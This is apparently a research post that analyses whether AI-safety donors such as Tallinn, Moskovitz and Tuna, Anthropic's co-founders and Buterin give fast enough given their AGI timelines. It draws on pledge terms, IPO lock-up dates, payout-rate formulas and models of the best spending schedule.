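Amodei's "could" doesn't show how likely he thought the early dates were. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he was about 90% confident of reaching this level within ten years. Anthropic had been firmer about the early dates in March 2025, when it told the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Kaplan told the *Guardian* in December 2025 that AI would be able to do most white-collar work within two to three years.

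A company that is raising money benefits from such forecasts, which is some reason to discount them as predictions. But they are the dates Amodei and Kaplan have chosen to put forward, and they are much more specific than anything Tallinn, Moskovitz or Tuna has said. The other five founders may not agree with these dates.

### An 80% pledge with no deadline

Each of Anthropic's founders has pledged 80% of their personal equity in the company to philanthropy. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). They are not legally binding, and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. The founders could use charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds or other vehicles (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly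 $80 billion*).

Like Moskovitz and Tuna's promise, the pledge therefore barely limits what a founder gives in any one year. Tallinn promised less money, but anyone could check each spring whether he had paid. The founders' pledge can't be checked this way, even though Amodei has been far more willing than Tallinn to give dates for AGI.

The pledge also isn't specifically for AI safety. Amodei presented it mainly as an answer to inequality. He worries that AI will concentrate wealth so heavily that it will "break society", and he thinks the people it makes rich have a duty to help. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Founders Pledge to Donate 80% of Wealth as AI Risks Mount* (2026) reports that he pointed to the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, the US programme against HIV, as proof that large-scale giving works.

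If powerful AI arrives soon, some uses of the founders' money are more urgent than others. Research on controlling AI has to happen before anyone builds a system that needs controlling. Money for people who lose their jobs to AI is most useful once they have lost them, which may be years after powerful AI arrives. Nobody can calculate a deadline for spending the money without knowing how the founders will divide it.

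Almost nothing is public about gifts the co-founders have already made under the pledge. In November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that at least one co-founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). He did not name the founder or give a sum.

Fear of losing control of Anthropic shouldn't keep the founders from giving. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single special share carries 50.1% of the vote on matters put to shareholders generally. The founders hold it through a jointly owned company. Sataua notes that each founder keeps a say in how that share votes as long as they retain 2% of the ordinary voting shares they held at the listing. They could give away 98% of their stakes, well beyond the pledge, without losing their say.

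### What the founders can sell, and when

Until November 2026 the founders' wealth was in shares of a private company, which are hard to sell. Each founder then sold about 3.38 million shares in the listing at $83 each, for roughly $280 million before tax. Each kept between 237 million and 241 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the next day's price (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*). So each has sold only about 1.4% of their stake.

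A lock-up agreement stops the founders from selling the rest of their shares straight away. Such agreements are normal after a listing, because the share price could fall sharply if insiders sold many shares at once. The founders can sell 29% of their remaining shares about 180 days after the debut, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). Canelakes reports that the full lock-up lasts up to 365 days from 18 November 2026, or ends earlier, after the company's results for the third quarter of 2027.

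These dates can be set against the forecasts:

| Date | Forecast for powerful AI | Share of the original stake each founder could have sold |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Within Anthropic's 2025 forecast, and one year after Amodei's 2026 essay | About 1.4% |
| Mid-May 2027 | Just after Anthropic's forecast window | About 30% |
| Mid-November 2027 | Between Amodei's one-year and two-year dates | All of it |
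| January 2028 | Two years after Amodei's essay | All of it |

Most of the pledged money could have little effect before Amodei's early dates for powerful AI. If powerful AI arrived in January 2027, the founders would have had only the money from the listing to spend beforehand, a little under $2 billion between them. If it arrived in January 2028, they would have had about two months when they could sell everything.

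Donating the shares instead of selling them would probably not solve this. Even if a founder were allowed to donate locked-up shares, the charity would presumably face the same restrictions and could not sell them to pay salaries.

The founders' small sale at the listing is poor evidence that they are in no hurry to give. Novaknown reports that investors ordered about six times as many shares as were on offer, so the founders might have been able to sell more. But large sales by all seven could have looked like a loss of confidence and lowered the share price.

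May 2027 will be a better test of whether the founders' giving matches their timelines. At the 24 November closing price of $81.91, 29% of each founder's remaining shares would be worth about $5.6 billion, or nearly $40 billion across all seven founders. A founder who expected powerful AI within a year and wanted to use the money before that AI arrived would have reason to start giving in May. The founders could choose recipients now, and any with other assets could start giving sooner.

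Donors who hold Anthropic shares may have to sell them into a weak market. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) calculates that other holders will be free to sell about 1.6 billion shares by early February, and another 1.7 billion after the annual results. Michael Kramer, the investor who wrote the article, expects this supply to push the price down.

The founders pledged a percentage of their equity rather than a sum in dollars, so a lower share price would shrink their gifts. The pledge was worth about $79 billion at the last private price, $112 billion at the listing price and $151 billion at the first public trade. Five days later it had fallen to $111 billion.

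### Employees' pledges and the company's own shares

Anthropic's employees have made separate pledges, and the company has set aside shares of its own. News reports sometimes add these together, but different people control the money. All values below use the listing price of $83.

| Whose money | Commitment | Rough value | When it could reach charities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven founders | 80% of their equity, not legally binding | $112bn | A little now, most from May or November 2027 |
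| Employees | Shares pledged through a company programme | $20bn | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Company, matching employees | One or three shares for each share pledged | $46bn | No fixed date for grants |
| Company, through its Public Benefit Fund | 846.8 million shares | $70bn | No timetable |

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the employee programme. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer staff. Canelakes cites a *TechCrunch* estimate that, at a stock price of $95, employees had pledged about $23 billion, which would bring in about $53 billion of company shares. That is an average of 2.3 matching shares per pledged share, so roughly two-thirds of the pledged money must come from employees who qualify for the higher match.

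The employees have pledged a much smaller share of their wealth than the founders have. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, puts the combined equity of the company's roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion. If both estimates are about right, the employees have pledged a tenth of it. The match more than triples what charities would receive.

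Some employees could give sooner than the founders. Current and former staff, consultants and directors other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares, worth about $26 billion at the listing price, from the first day of trading. But many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to Pollard. Some pledged shares will also go into donor-advised funds, which have no minimum payout, so an employee can complete a donation years before any charity gets the money.

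Anthropic wholly owns the Public Benefit Fund. The fund received 5% of the company's shares, counting those the company might still have to issue, and Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. *TechCrunch* reported that the baseline is the listing price, which would make the next addition possible at about $124.50 a share. The fund is not a private foundation, so it doesn't have to pay out 5% a year.

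Anthropic has also promised smaller amounts separately from the fund, including $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers in nonprofits, and $50 million for Bay Area charities. None of this counts towards any founder's payout rate, because it is the company's money.

People who work with donors disagree about how quickly the new donors will give. Adam Nash, who runs the donor-advised fund provider Daffy, told Pollard that he expects AI workers to give faster than earlier generations because they can already see AI's effects. His company would benefit if they did. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, also expects more urgency, but has found that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, warned that spending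 charitable money well is hard.

Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that leading AI companies would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic wealth. She assumed donors would spend 10% of it a year, twice the legal minimum for foundations. Even at that pace, 59% of the money would remain after five years if share prices stayed flat. Berger, whose organisation hopes to advise some of these donors, told Smith he had "basically no idea" how much they would give through it.

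### Vitalik Buterin

Vitalik Buterin co-created Ethereum, the network whose currency is ether. In a January 2025 essay, *d/acc: one year later*, he took seriously the possibility of AGI within about three years and superintelligence about three years after that. In *My response to AI 2027*, published that July, he wrote that his own timelines were longer than 2027. He seems to regard AGI before 2030 as a real possibility, but these remarks don't include a median estimate.

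Buterin made his largest gift for reducing risks from AI and other technologies well before either essay. The creators of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu had sent him an enormous number of coins without being asked, and in 2021 he gave many of them to the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded. The institute valued the gift at more than $650 million when it arrived, over four times what Tallinn gave during his five-year pledge. That value was partly theoretical, because nobody could have sold so many coins at once without driving down the price.

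Buterin gave the coins away extremely quickly, but AGI is a poor explanation for the speed. He had not planned on having the money, and the coins could have lost most of their value within days. Much of the money reached researchers later, if at all, because the institute runs its own campaigns as well as making grants.

His more recent giving has at least a rough timeframe. In January 2026 he announced that he had withdrawn 16,384 ether, then worth about $45 million, to spend over the next few years on open and secure software and hardware. Some of this work could help people defend themselves against misuse of AI, but it is broader than AI safety. Spending the money over a few years would fit AGI around 2030, but it is also ordinary for a funding programme.

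### When wealth grows faster than giving

Donors who hold shares in AI companies can give more each year while giving away a smaller percentage of their wealth. Their shares tend to rise in value when AI advances, so their wealth can grow much faster than their gifts.

The value of Anthropic's shares is closely tied to AI progress. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing, Mowshowitz (2026) describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI would help build better AI. If the plan works, the shares should become more valuable just as powerful AI gets closer.

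The value of a founder's stake can change very quickly. In October 2026 each Anthropic co-founder's stake was worth about $14 billion at the last private price (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). A month later it was worth about $20 billion, so a $1 billion gift would have gone from 7% of the stake to 5%.

Suppose a donor starts with $2 billion in an AI company's shares. The shares double in price every year, and at the end of each year the donor gives 50% more than the year before.

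| Year | Wealth at the start | Given that year | Payout rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00bn | $100M | 5.0% |
| 2 | $3.90bn | $150M | 3.8% |
| 3 | $7.65bn | $225M | 2.9% |
| 4 | $15.08bn | $338M | 2.2% |

Grantees' funding would more than triple in three years. Yet the donor would give about $810 million over the four years and finish with nearly $30 billion. Just to keep the payout rate at 5%, the donor would have to give about $750 million in the fourth year.

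The rule behind the table is simple. If gifts grow by a fraction s each year, the shares return r and this year's payout rate is p, then

next year's payout rate = p × (1 + s) / (1 + r − p)

The payout rate falls whenever s is smaller than r − p. In the first year of the example, s is 0.5 and r − p is 0.95, so the rate drops to 1.5/1.95, or 77%, of its previous level. Tallinn's Anthropic holding can lower his payout rate in the same way.

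If a donor's timeline shortens as their holding rises, their giving has to grow faster than the holding to be spent in time. A donor with $2 billion who plans to spend it evenly over ten years would give $200 million a year. If an AI breakthrough then doubled the fortune to $4 billion and convinced the donor that only five years remained, they would need to give $800 million a year, ignoring any later returns. Doubling their gifts to $400 million a year would provide only half of that.

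A crash can instead raise the percentage, as Moskovitz and Tuna's losses did in 2022. If AI disappoints investors, a donor may therefore seem to be giving faster just when AGI looks further away.

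## Does the pace of giving follow the timelines?

On most estimates of their wealth, Tallinn, Moskovitz and Tuna have given too slowly to ever use up their fortunes, let alone by an early AGI date. Their giving has risen as predicted AGI dates have moved closer. But their assets have also grown in value, and there are now more people working on their grants and more projects worth funding.

### Pace compared with stated timelines

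The table below assumes a 5% return. Tallinn's giving is from 2024, the last year he reported. For Moskovitz and Tuna, $600 million and $800 million are two estimates for 2025, and $1.6 billion is a rough guess for 2026. The guess assumes that they provide four-fifths of the $2 billion that Coefficient was on track to give, the same share as in 2025. A figure above 100% in the last column means the fortune would grow.

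| Donor | Stated timeline | Giving horizon | Giving and wealth | Payout rate | Implied horizon | Left after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn | "Probably years, not decades" | None | $51M from $0.9bn | 5.7% | 43 years | 96% |
| Tallinn | Same | None | $51M from $3bn | 1.7% | Never runs out | 119% |
| Tallinn | Same | None | $51M from $11.5bn | 0.4% | Never runs out | 126% |
| Moskovitz and Tuna | Moskovitz's includes early dates; neither names a year | Their lifetimes | $600M from $10bn | 6% | 36 years | 94% |
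| Moskovitz and Tuna | Same | Their lifetimes | $600M from $20bn | 3% | Never runs out | 111% |
| Moskovitz and Tuna | Same | Their lifetimes | $800M from $20bn | 4% | Never runs out | 106% |
| Moskovitz and Tuna | Same | Their lifetimes | $1.6bn from $20bn | 8% | 20 years | 83% |
| Each Anthropic co-founder | Amodei: perhaps by January 2028, perhaps much later | None | Gifts unknown, $23–24bn | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
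| Buterin | AGI before 2030 is a real possibility | A few years, for one $45M fund | Wealth unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

How long Tallinn's money would last depends almost entirely on which wealth estimate is right. At $900 million, the estimate from 2019, it would last 43 years. At $1 billion it would last 79 years, and above $1.02 billion it would never run out. The $11.5 billion estimate is much more believable for 2026, but it makes his 2024 payout rate look too low because Anthropic was worth far less then.

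Even on the most favourable estimate, Tallinn's giving was a little slow for his own timeline. Suppose he had only $900 million and "not decades" means AGI within 20 years, the loosest reading. He would have to give $71 million a year to spend everything by then, or $114 million a year if AGI were ten years away. His $51 million a year would meet the 20-year deadline only if his investments earned less than about 1.3% a year. He has never promised to meet such a deadline, so he hasn't broken a commitment by giving more slowly.

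Moskovitz and Tuna have named no year for AGI, so their only deadline is their promise to give everything away in their lifetimes. If they have $20 billion and forty years, they need to give about $1.16 billion a year to meet that deadline. In 2025 they gave between 50% and 70% of that amount. To finish in five years, they would need to give $4.5 billion a year, roughly six or seven times their 2025 giving.

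The couple's giving in 2026 looks fast enough for the lifetime promise, but that pace may not last. About half of Coefficient's expected total is a $1 billion commitment to health charities recommended by GiveWell, which Coefficient originally set at $175 million. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) calls the increase "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state". If the extra $825 million all came from the couple, they would have given about $775 million without it, so a 5% return on $20 billion would again more than cover their gifts.

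This fortune has also earned more than 5% a year. Moskovitz was worth $9.6 billion in December 2016, according to *What America's Second Richest Entrepreneur Under 40 Wants You to Know* (Covello, 2016). Over the next nine years, he and Tuna gave away roughly $4 billion and still had about $20 billion at the end. That implies a return of around 11–12% a year, or a little less if the 2016 figure left out money already in their foundation. At that rate, they would have to give over $2 billion a year to stop the fortune growing. Even a 3% return on $20 billion would be $600 million, enough to cover the lower estimate of their 2025 giving without shrinking the fortune.

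The Anthropic co-founders' payout rates can't be calculated because the size of their gifts is unknown, although their wealth is now fairly well documented. FutureSearch (2026) estimates that each was worth $23–24 billion after the first day of trading, whereas NDTV reported $8 billion each in May. Much of the difference came from better information. In October, each stake was worth about $14 billion at the same share price as in May, apparently because earlier estimates had assumed smaller stakes. Using the May figure would have overstated a founder's payout rate by about 75%.

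FutureSearch mentions one possible early gift. It excludes from Dario Amodei's wealth 4.6 million shares in a donor-advised fund, which he votes only by proxy. If he donated them, he has given away shares worth $447 million at the first day's closing price, about 2% of his stake. There is no sign yet that any of this has reached a charity. To spend their $112 billion pledge evenly over five years, the seven founders would need to give about $25 billion a year, two and a half times what Gates plans.

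### Giving to AI safety alone

AI grants alone can't give an implied horizon, but reversing the formula gives the size of the fund that a given level of spending would exhaust by a given date.

The couple's advisers made about $400 million in AI safety grants in 2025. If the couple supplied all of it and gave the same amount every year, they would use up $1.8 billion in five years, or $6.9 billion in forty. That pace would suit a donor with a $20 billion fortune who had set aside 9% of it for AI safety and expected AGI around 2030, but it would equally suit one who had set aside 35% and felt no need to finish before 2065. The couple haven't said how much they have reserved for AI, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to theirs.

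Their giving in 2024 is easier to judge because it was so low. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* puts the couple's AI safety giving that year at $63.6 million, about 0.3% of $20 billion. Five years of grants at that level would use less than 2% of the fortune. From 2017 to 2024, by the same source's estimate, they gave AI safety about $336 million, or 12% of their total giving.

Berger also wrote in March 2025 that the rate of spending on technical research in 2024 had been "too slow" and that his organisation was now catching up. Grants for technical research more than tripled in 2025. The broader AI safety total rose even faster, but it may include some work outside AI.

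Tallinn doesn't divide his yearly totals by cause, so there is no equivalent calculation for him.

### Forecasts and giving since 2020

If donors were responding to AGI timelines, their giving should have risen when those timelines shortened. Tallinn, Moskovitz and Tuna have published too few AGI predictions of their own to test this, so the best substitute is a series of well-known forecasts they could have read.

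Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, put the median date for transformative AI at about 2050 in a 2020 draft report. In August 2022 she moved it to about 2040. In a large 2022 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance of AI that could do every task by 2060. In a survey a year later, that date had also moved earlier, to 2047.

Kokotajlo's timelines were much shorter, but they did not move steadily in one direction. In February 2024 he gave a 50% chance of AGI within about three years. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published alongside *AI 2027*, gave a substantial chance that AI would be superhuman at coding by the end of 2027, but the following month Lifland moved his forecast to a later date.

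Kokotajlo and Lifland later switched to forecasting an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. AGI should not arrive before an automated coder, so at the end of 2025 his median for AGI must have been late 2029 or later. That is more than two years later than his median in February 2024.

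His group's forecasts then moved earlier throughout 2026. The change was slight in August, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November the group gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

| Year | Forecast | Coefficient, all causes | Coefficient, AI safety | Tallinn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Cotra: about 2050 | $271M | $15M | $4.3M |
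| 2021 | No major update in this series | Over $400M | No comparable figure | $22M |
| 2022 | Cotra: about 2040; researchers: 2060 | Over $650M | No comparable figure | $23M |
| 2023 | Researchers: 2047 | Over $700M expected | No comparable figure | $44M |
| 2024 | Kokotajlo: AGI by about early 2027 | $650–700M | About $64M | $51M |
| 2025 | Kokotajlo: automated coder in late 2029, by year's end | Over $1bn | About $400M | No total published |
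| 2026 | Kokotajlo: automated coder in mid-2028, then earlier | On track for $2bn | $1bn expected, but doubtful | No total published |

The forecasts cover different milestones, so it is mainly useful to compare forecasts by the same person or survey over time. Some forecasters also still expected later dates, including the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, whose median was 2050 in spring 2026.

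The couple's giving matched these changes poorly before 2026. Open Philanthropy's annual grants more than doubled between 2020 and 2022, but they had already passed $400 million before Cotra published her shorter timeline. The survey date moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, yet total giving barely changed from 2022 to 2024. AI grants jumped in 2025, even though Kokotajlo had lengthened his timelines.

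Timelines could still explain the pace of giving if donations followed after a delay. Moskovitz and his advisers may have become more worried in 2023 and needed two years to find people and projects. That is plausible, but an explanation that allows any delay could fit almost any pattern of giving.

It also matters whose forecasts the advisers were following. In spring 2025, when Lifland was about to lengthen his timelines, Berger thought that timelines had "seemingly shortened". He called it a central and open question whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster because of AI.

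Tallinn's giving rose every year from 2020 to 2024. This is consistent with steadily shortening AGI timelines, but also with the rising price of ether, which determined his minimum giving.

Giving matches the timelines best in 2026, when forecasts shortened and total giving roughly doubled. But much of the increase went to health. Open Philanthropy gave $87 million to GiveWell's recommendations in 2024. If it gave a similar amount in 2025, the 2026 commitment to them accounts for about $900 million of the roughly $1 billion rise in Coefficient's total.

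The $1 billion expected for AI safety in 2026 looks too high, because together with the GiveWell commitment it would use up the whole $2 billion and leave nothing for farm animals, housing or scientific research. The figure could still be right if the total turns out larger. Berger told Smith before September that Coefficient had already spent more than twice as much as in the previous year.

### Why giving rose

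Coefficient Giving's July 2026 announcement is the best evidence on why the couple are giving faster, because it ranks the reasons. The most important was that Coefficient expected more money in future from Good Ventures and others, and much of that money depended on "extremely volatile assets". Rapid AI progress was "a secondary factor". The third reason was that Good Ventures had long wanted to spend faster, and its advisers were now deferring to it more.

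Expecting more money later can be a good reason to spend now. If charities can save a year of healthy life for $100 today, but several new donors arrive in 2028 and fund the cheapest projects, the next year of life might cost $200. A donor with a fixed sum could therefore save more lives by spending some of it before they arrive. Charities also need time to hire and expand before they can use much larger sums. Coefficient halved its cost-effectiveness standard for these programmes, which allowed it to fund many more projects.

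AI timelines were a factor in this decision. Coefficient expects that transformative AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world so much richer that poor countries need less charity. Money for malaria nets would then do more good before AGI than after it. A shorter timeline therefore gives the couple a reason to speed up their health giving too, an effect that counting only AI grants would miss. Coefficient added that Berger and Otis Reid, who runs its health programmes, have different timelines.

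Coefficient's account of its own reasons isn't conclusive. It was explaining a gift to global health, so it may have given AI less weight than in a post about AI safety. It also said it was rapidly expanding its AI work because AI might be transformative in the coming years. Timelines probably matter more to its AI budget than to its total budget.

Asset prices explain the earlier pattern better than timelines do. After the couple's assets fell in 2022, Open Philanthropy scaled back its plans, even though forecasters were predicting AGI sooner and Moskovitz's own timelines had shortened. This is only one episode, and spending on AI may have changed differently from total spending.

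Staff growth fits the figures about equally well. Open Philanthropy grew from just over 100 people to nearly 150 during 2024. It had expected to give over $700 million in 2023, or about $7 million for each person it employed at the start of 2024. In 2025 it gave over $1 billion, again about $7 million for each person it employed at the start of the year. This doesn't prove that a lack of staff was limiting its giving, since it may have hired people because it planned to give more.

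There is better evidence of a staff shortage in AI safety. Berger blamed the slow spending of 2024 partly on difficulty hiring senior people. The organisation had searched for an experienced outsider to lead its technical AI grants, failed to find one, and promoted somebody from within late that year, shortly before technical grants rose sharply. The AI boom that makes the work more urgent also makes grantmakers harder to hire, because Coefficient Giving has to compete for staff with AI companies, where some candidates could earn millions of dollars a year.

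In 2026 Coefficient partly avoided the limit by giving $1 billion through GiveWell, whose staff select the grants. It chose GiveWell partly because this let it increase its giving quickly with little extra administration.

The number of fundable projects grew too. Berger's other explanation for 2024 was disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants. He thought his team had been slow to notice that more capable AI was making safety research more useful, because researchers could now test predicted dangers on real systems. This would have increased grants even if nobody had changed their AGI timeline. By September 2026, Coefficient Giving was asking whether its health programmes would have enough projects to fund. Its *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) says that a shortage of concrete plans, and of leaders to carry them out, could become a big problem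 as new donors arrive.

These causes are hard to separate because AI progress affects all of them. A much better model can shorten donors' timelines, raise the value of AI shares, give safety researchers something new to study and lead more people to apply for grants, possibly all within a few months. We would therefore expect giving to rise after 2022 whether donors were responding to their timelines, the value of their shares or the quality of the applications.

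Moskovitz and Tuna's advisers had planned since 2015 to raise the couple's giving gradually to a spend-down rate, which could also explain the increase. The couple would probably have given much more in 2025 than in 2015 even if they had never heard of AGI.

The small number of donors makes this harder to resolve. Moskovitz and Tuna decide together, so only two sets of yearly figures are long enough to use, theirs and Tallinn's. Tallinn's five totals give four year-to-year changes, all increases. Any two things that mostly rise over the same few years will seem related. A stronger test would need several years in which donors' own timelines lengthened, to see whether their giving then slowed.

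Nobody appears to have published a comparison of individual donors' AGI timelines with their payout rates. The closest attempt is the reader's question that drew Tallinn's "no plan" reply. Cook and Corlouer recommend spending at least 5% of capital a year, but they compared only the field as a whole with that minimum, not individual donors. Moskovitz and Tuna's rate reached about 2% of $20 billion in 2025, up from 0.3% the year before. Their capital must also fund other causes, so 5% may be too high a standard for them.

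Giving in 2027 may provide a better test of whether timelines affect donors' pace. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its timelines, while Anthropic's shares fell 16% between the close of their first day of trading and 24 November. If AI share prices keep falling and forecasts keep shortening, donors will have less money to give in 2027 and, by those forecasts, less time to give it. An increase in their AI safety grants that year would be stronger evidence of an effect than anything in the record so far.

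## Why a donor who expects AGI soon might still give slowly

Tallinn, Moskovitz and Tuna give far more slowly than they would need to if they planned to spend everything before an early AGI date. The case that they should speed up has three premises:

1. AGI will probably arrive soon.
2. Money will do little good once AGI has arrived.
3. Good uses for very large sums exist now.

If all three claims are true, a donor who wants to do as much good as possible should give most of the money away within a few years. But a donor could reasonably doubt any of them.

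### AGI may not come soon

A donor who sees a 60% chance of AGI by 2030 also sees a 40% chance that it comes later or never. Delaney writes in *What timelines to act on* that, in theory, people should consider what their actions would achieve on every timeline, weighting each by its likelihood.

Suppose a donor has $10 billion and AGI will arrive in either 2029 or 2041. The donor can give once now and once in 2040. Money kept until 2040 grows 5% a year and roughly doubles, but it is useless if AGI comes in 2029. Money given now helps in either case, because the research it pays for will still exist in 2041. In each round of giving, four times as much money does only twice as much good.

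Let x be the share given now, G the factor by which the kept money grows, and u the chance that the kept money will still be useful. The expected good is then proportional to

√x + u·√(G(1 − x))

and it is greatest when

x = 1 / (1 + G·u²)

Here G is 2 and u is the chance that AGI doesn't arrive until 2041.

| Chance of AGI in 2029 | Give now | Keep for 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3.8bn | $6.2bn |
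| 30% | $5.1bn | $4.9bn |
| 50% | $6.7bn | $3.3bn |
| 80% | $9.3bn | $0.7bn |

Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive is a good reason to keep some money in every case, but the donor should keep most of it only if the chance of AGI in 2029 is below about 29%. Uncertainty is therefore a poor reason to give only 3% or 4% a year if the donor thinks AGI will more likely than not arrive by 2029.

Cook and Corlouer reached a similar result with a much more detailed model, in which a funder buys safety research and influence over AI developers. When they assumed that making AGI safe was moderately difficult and that the median date for AGI was 2030, the funder did best by spending about 30% of its capital a year until 2030. The best rate fell to about 12% with a median of 2040 and about 10% with a median of 2050.

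Giving too slowly also did less harm in Cook and Corlouer's model than one might expect. The best plan was generally only 5–15% better than spending just the investment returns. A follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook 2022), looked at funders who plan for the wrong date. A funder nearly certain of medium timelines did 40% better after switching to a plan for short ones, while the opposite correction brought a 20% gain. All of these figures rest on Cook and Corlouer's guesses about the inputs, but they suggest that planning for too late a date is a worse mistake than planning for too early a one.

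A donor might also plan for a later date because money could achieve more if AGI comes later. MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor argue this in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which compares futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. If it happens by 2027, they expect a shortage of talented people, because there is too little time to train researchers or build organisations that could use tens of billions of dollars. They therefore argue that experienced researchers who can start today should focus on early dates, and funders on dates closer to 2035.

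MacAskill and Taylor also think that avoiding an AI takeover would be worth more in 2035 than in 2027, partly because a slower transition makes it less likely that a handful of people seize power. Taylor estimates that the future would be 29% more valuable in the 2035 case, and MacAskill estimates 54%. They warn that they might have reached a different ranking on another day.

Their comparison deliberately leaves out how likely each date is. A donor who thinks 2027 is twice as likely as 2035, and that money could reduce the risk equally in either case, should still prioritize 2027, because a factor of two outweighs even MacAskill's 54%. Cook and Corlouer likewise found that saving for a late AGI date while expecting an early one was only occasionally the best plan.

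### Money may still be useful after AGI

The second premise can greatly change the best rate of giving. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a simple model in which the best rate is 5% a year even when the median AGI date is ten years away. In an earlier version, money left over after AGI had no value, and the best plan was to spend a much larger share each decade or, under some conditions, everything at once.

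Donors may also have time to spend money after AGI arrives. In Forethought's October 2026 podcast episode *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures*, MacAskill and Taylor discuss why donors might buy AI labour during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI does the work of AI researchers and improves itself very quickly. They also discuss how donors might spend money after superintelligence exists.

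MacAskill and another colleague, Tom Davidson, made a fuller case for waiting in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* They think a donor who takes transformative AI seriously should expect very high investment returns, plausibly 10 to 100 times the original sum, because markets don't seem to have priced it in. AI that could replace human workers would also solve the hiring problem. A funder who might need years to find 1,000 good safety researchers today could then pay for 1,000 copies of one good AI researcher immediately.

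The donor could direct these AI researchers to work that might otherwise fall behind, such as defences against biological weapons, computer security, and interpretability (working out what happens inside AI systems). MacAskill and Davidson also expect bargains for donors who adapt faster than large institutions. They think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, so it applies mainly to people as rich as Tallinn, Moskovitz and Tuna.

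According to Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill suggested in a draft that a large donor might give 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund, which runs a platform for funding charitable projects, thinks it should be 30–50%. At their 2025 pace, Moskovitz and Tuna would give about 10–14% of a $20 billion fortune over three and a half years, which is more than MacAskill suggested but much less than Manifund recommends.

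The two sides could disagree this much even if they expected AGI on the same date. Under the formula above, a donor who expects money to grow twentyfold and is sure it will still be useful should give about 5% now. A donor who expects the same growth but sees only a 22–34% chance that late money will be useful should give 30–50% now. Neither side used this formula, but it shows how much the share to give now depends on whether late money will be useful.

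Manifund's main objection to waiting is that everybody else's money will grow too. Suppose a donor could give $1 billion this year and provide half of all philanthropic funding. If the donor waits until the money has grown tenfold, other donors with AI shares may by then be giving $1 trillion a year, and the donor's $10 billion would be only 1% of the total. The objection is strong if a donor's influence depends on their share of the funding, but weaker if there is so much useful work for AI researchers to do that $10 billion still buys ten times as much of it.

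AI labour might also be expensive just when it is most useful to a donor. AI companies would want the chips it runs on for their own research, and they could probably outbid most charities.

Events could also move too fast for grantmakers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a century of technological progress in a few years, with one hard-to-reverse decision after another. If that century of progress took four years, about 17 years' worth of ordinary progress would happen during an eight-month grant round like the Survival and Flourishing Fund's. AI could speed up grantmaking too, but MacAskill worries that donors may only learn to give well at scale by trying things in the real world one after another, which AI labour can't speed up.

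Manifund also objects to the plan itself, because a donor who waits until AI is much more capable, and then gives it hundreds of billions of dollars to make AI safe, may simply be letting AI take over. The forum version of *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* quotes a harsher argument from Mowshowitz that by the time the money is ready, either people will have already lost, or they will be winning and funding will be abundant.

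Mowshowitz's dilemma leaves out a middle case, in which the outcome is still open and extra AI researchers could change it. How much money a donor should keep depends on how likely that case is and how long it would last, which could be years if AI progress after AGI is fairly slow, or only weeks if it is fast.

The donor also has to stay rich that long. Contrary to popular belief, money will probably still matter after AGI, because AI that replaces workers makes owning things matter more relative to working. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* makes this argument, and counts factories and data centres as capital along with money. But it mainly warns that societies will have less reason to care about people once they don't need human labour. A donor who took that warning seriously might want to act while people still have influence. A government could also seize or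 heavily tax AI fortunes, or an AI system that escaped human control could ignore property rights.

The case for giving slowly also depends on the donor's aims. A commenter on the forum version of *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* points out that MacAskill sees enormous differences between the possible futures in which humanity survives. If a donor mainly wants to move the world from a good future to the best one, much of the important work may come after AGI, which gives that donor more reason to wait than one who mainly wants to prevent extinction.

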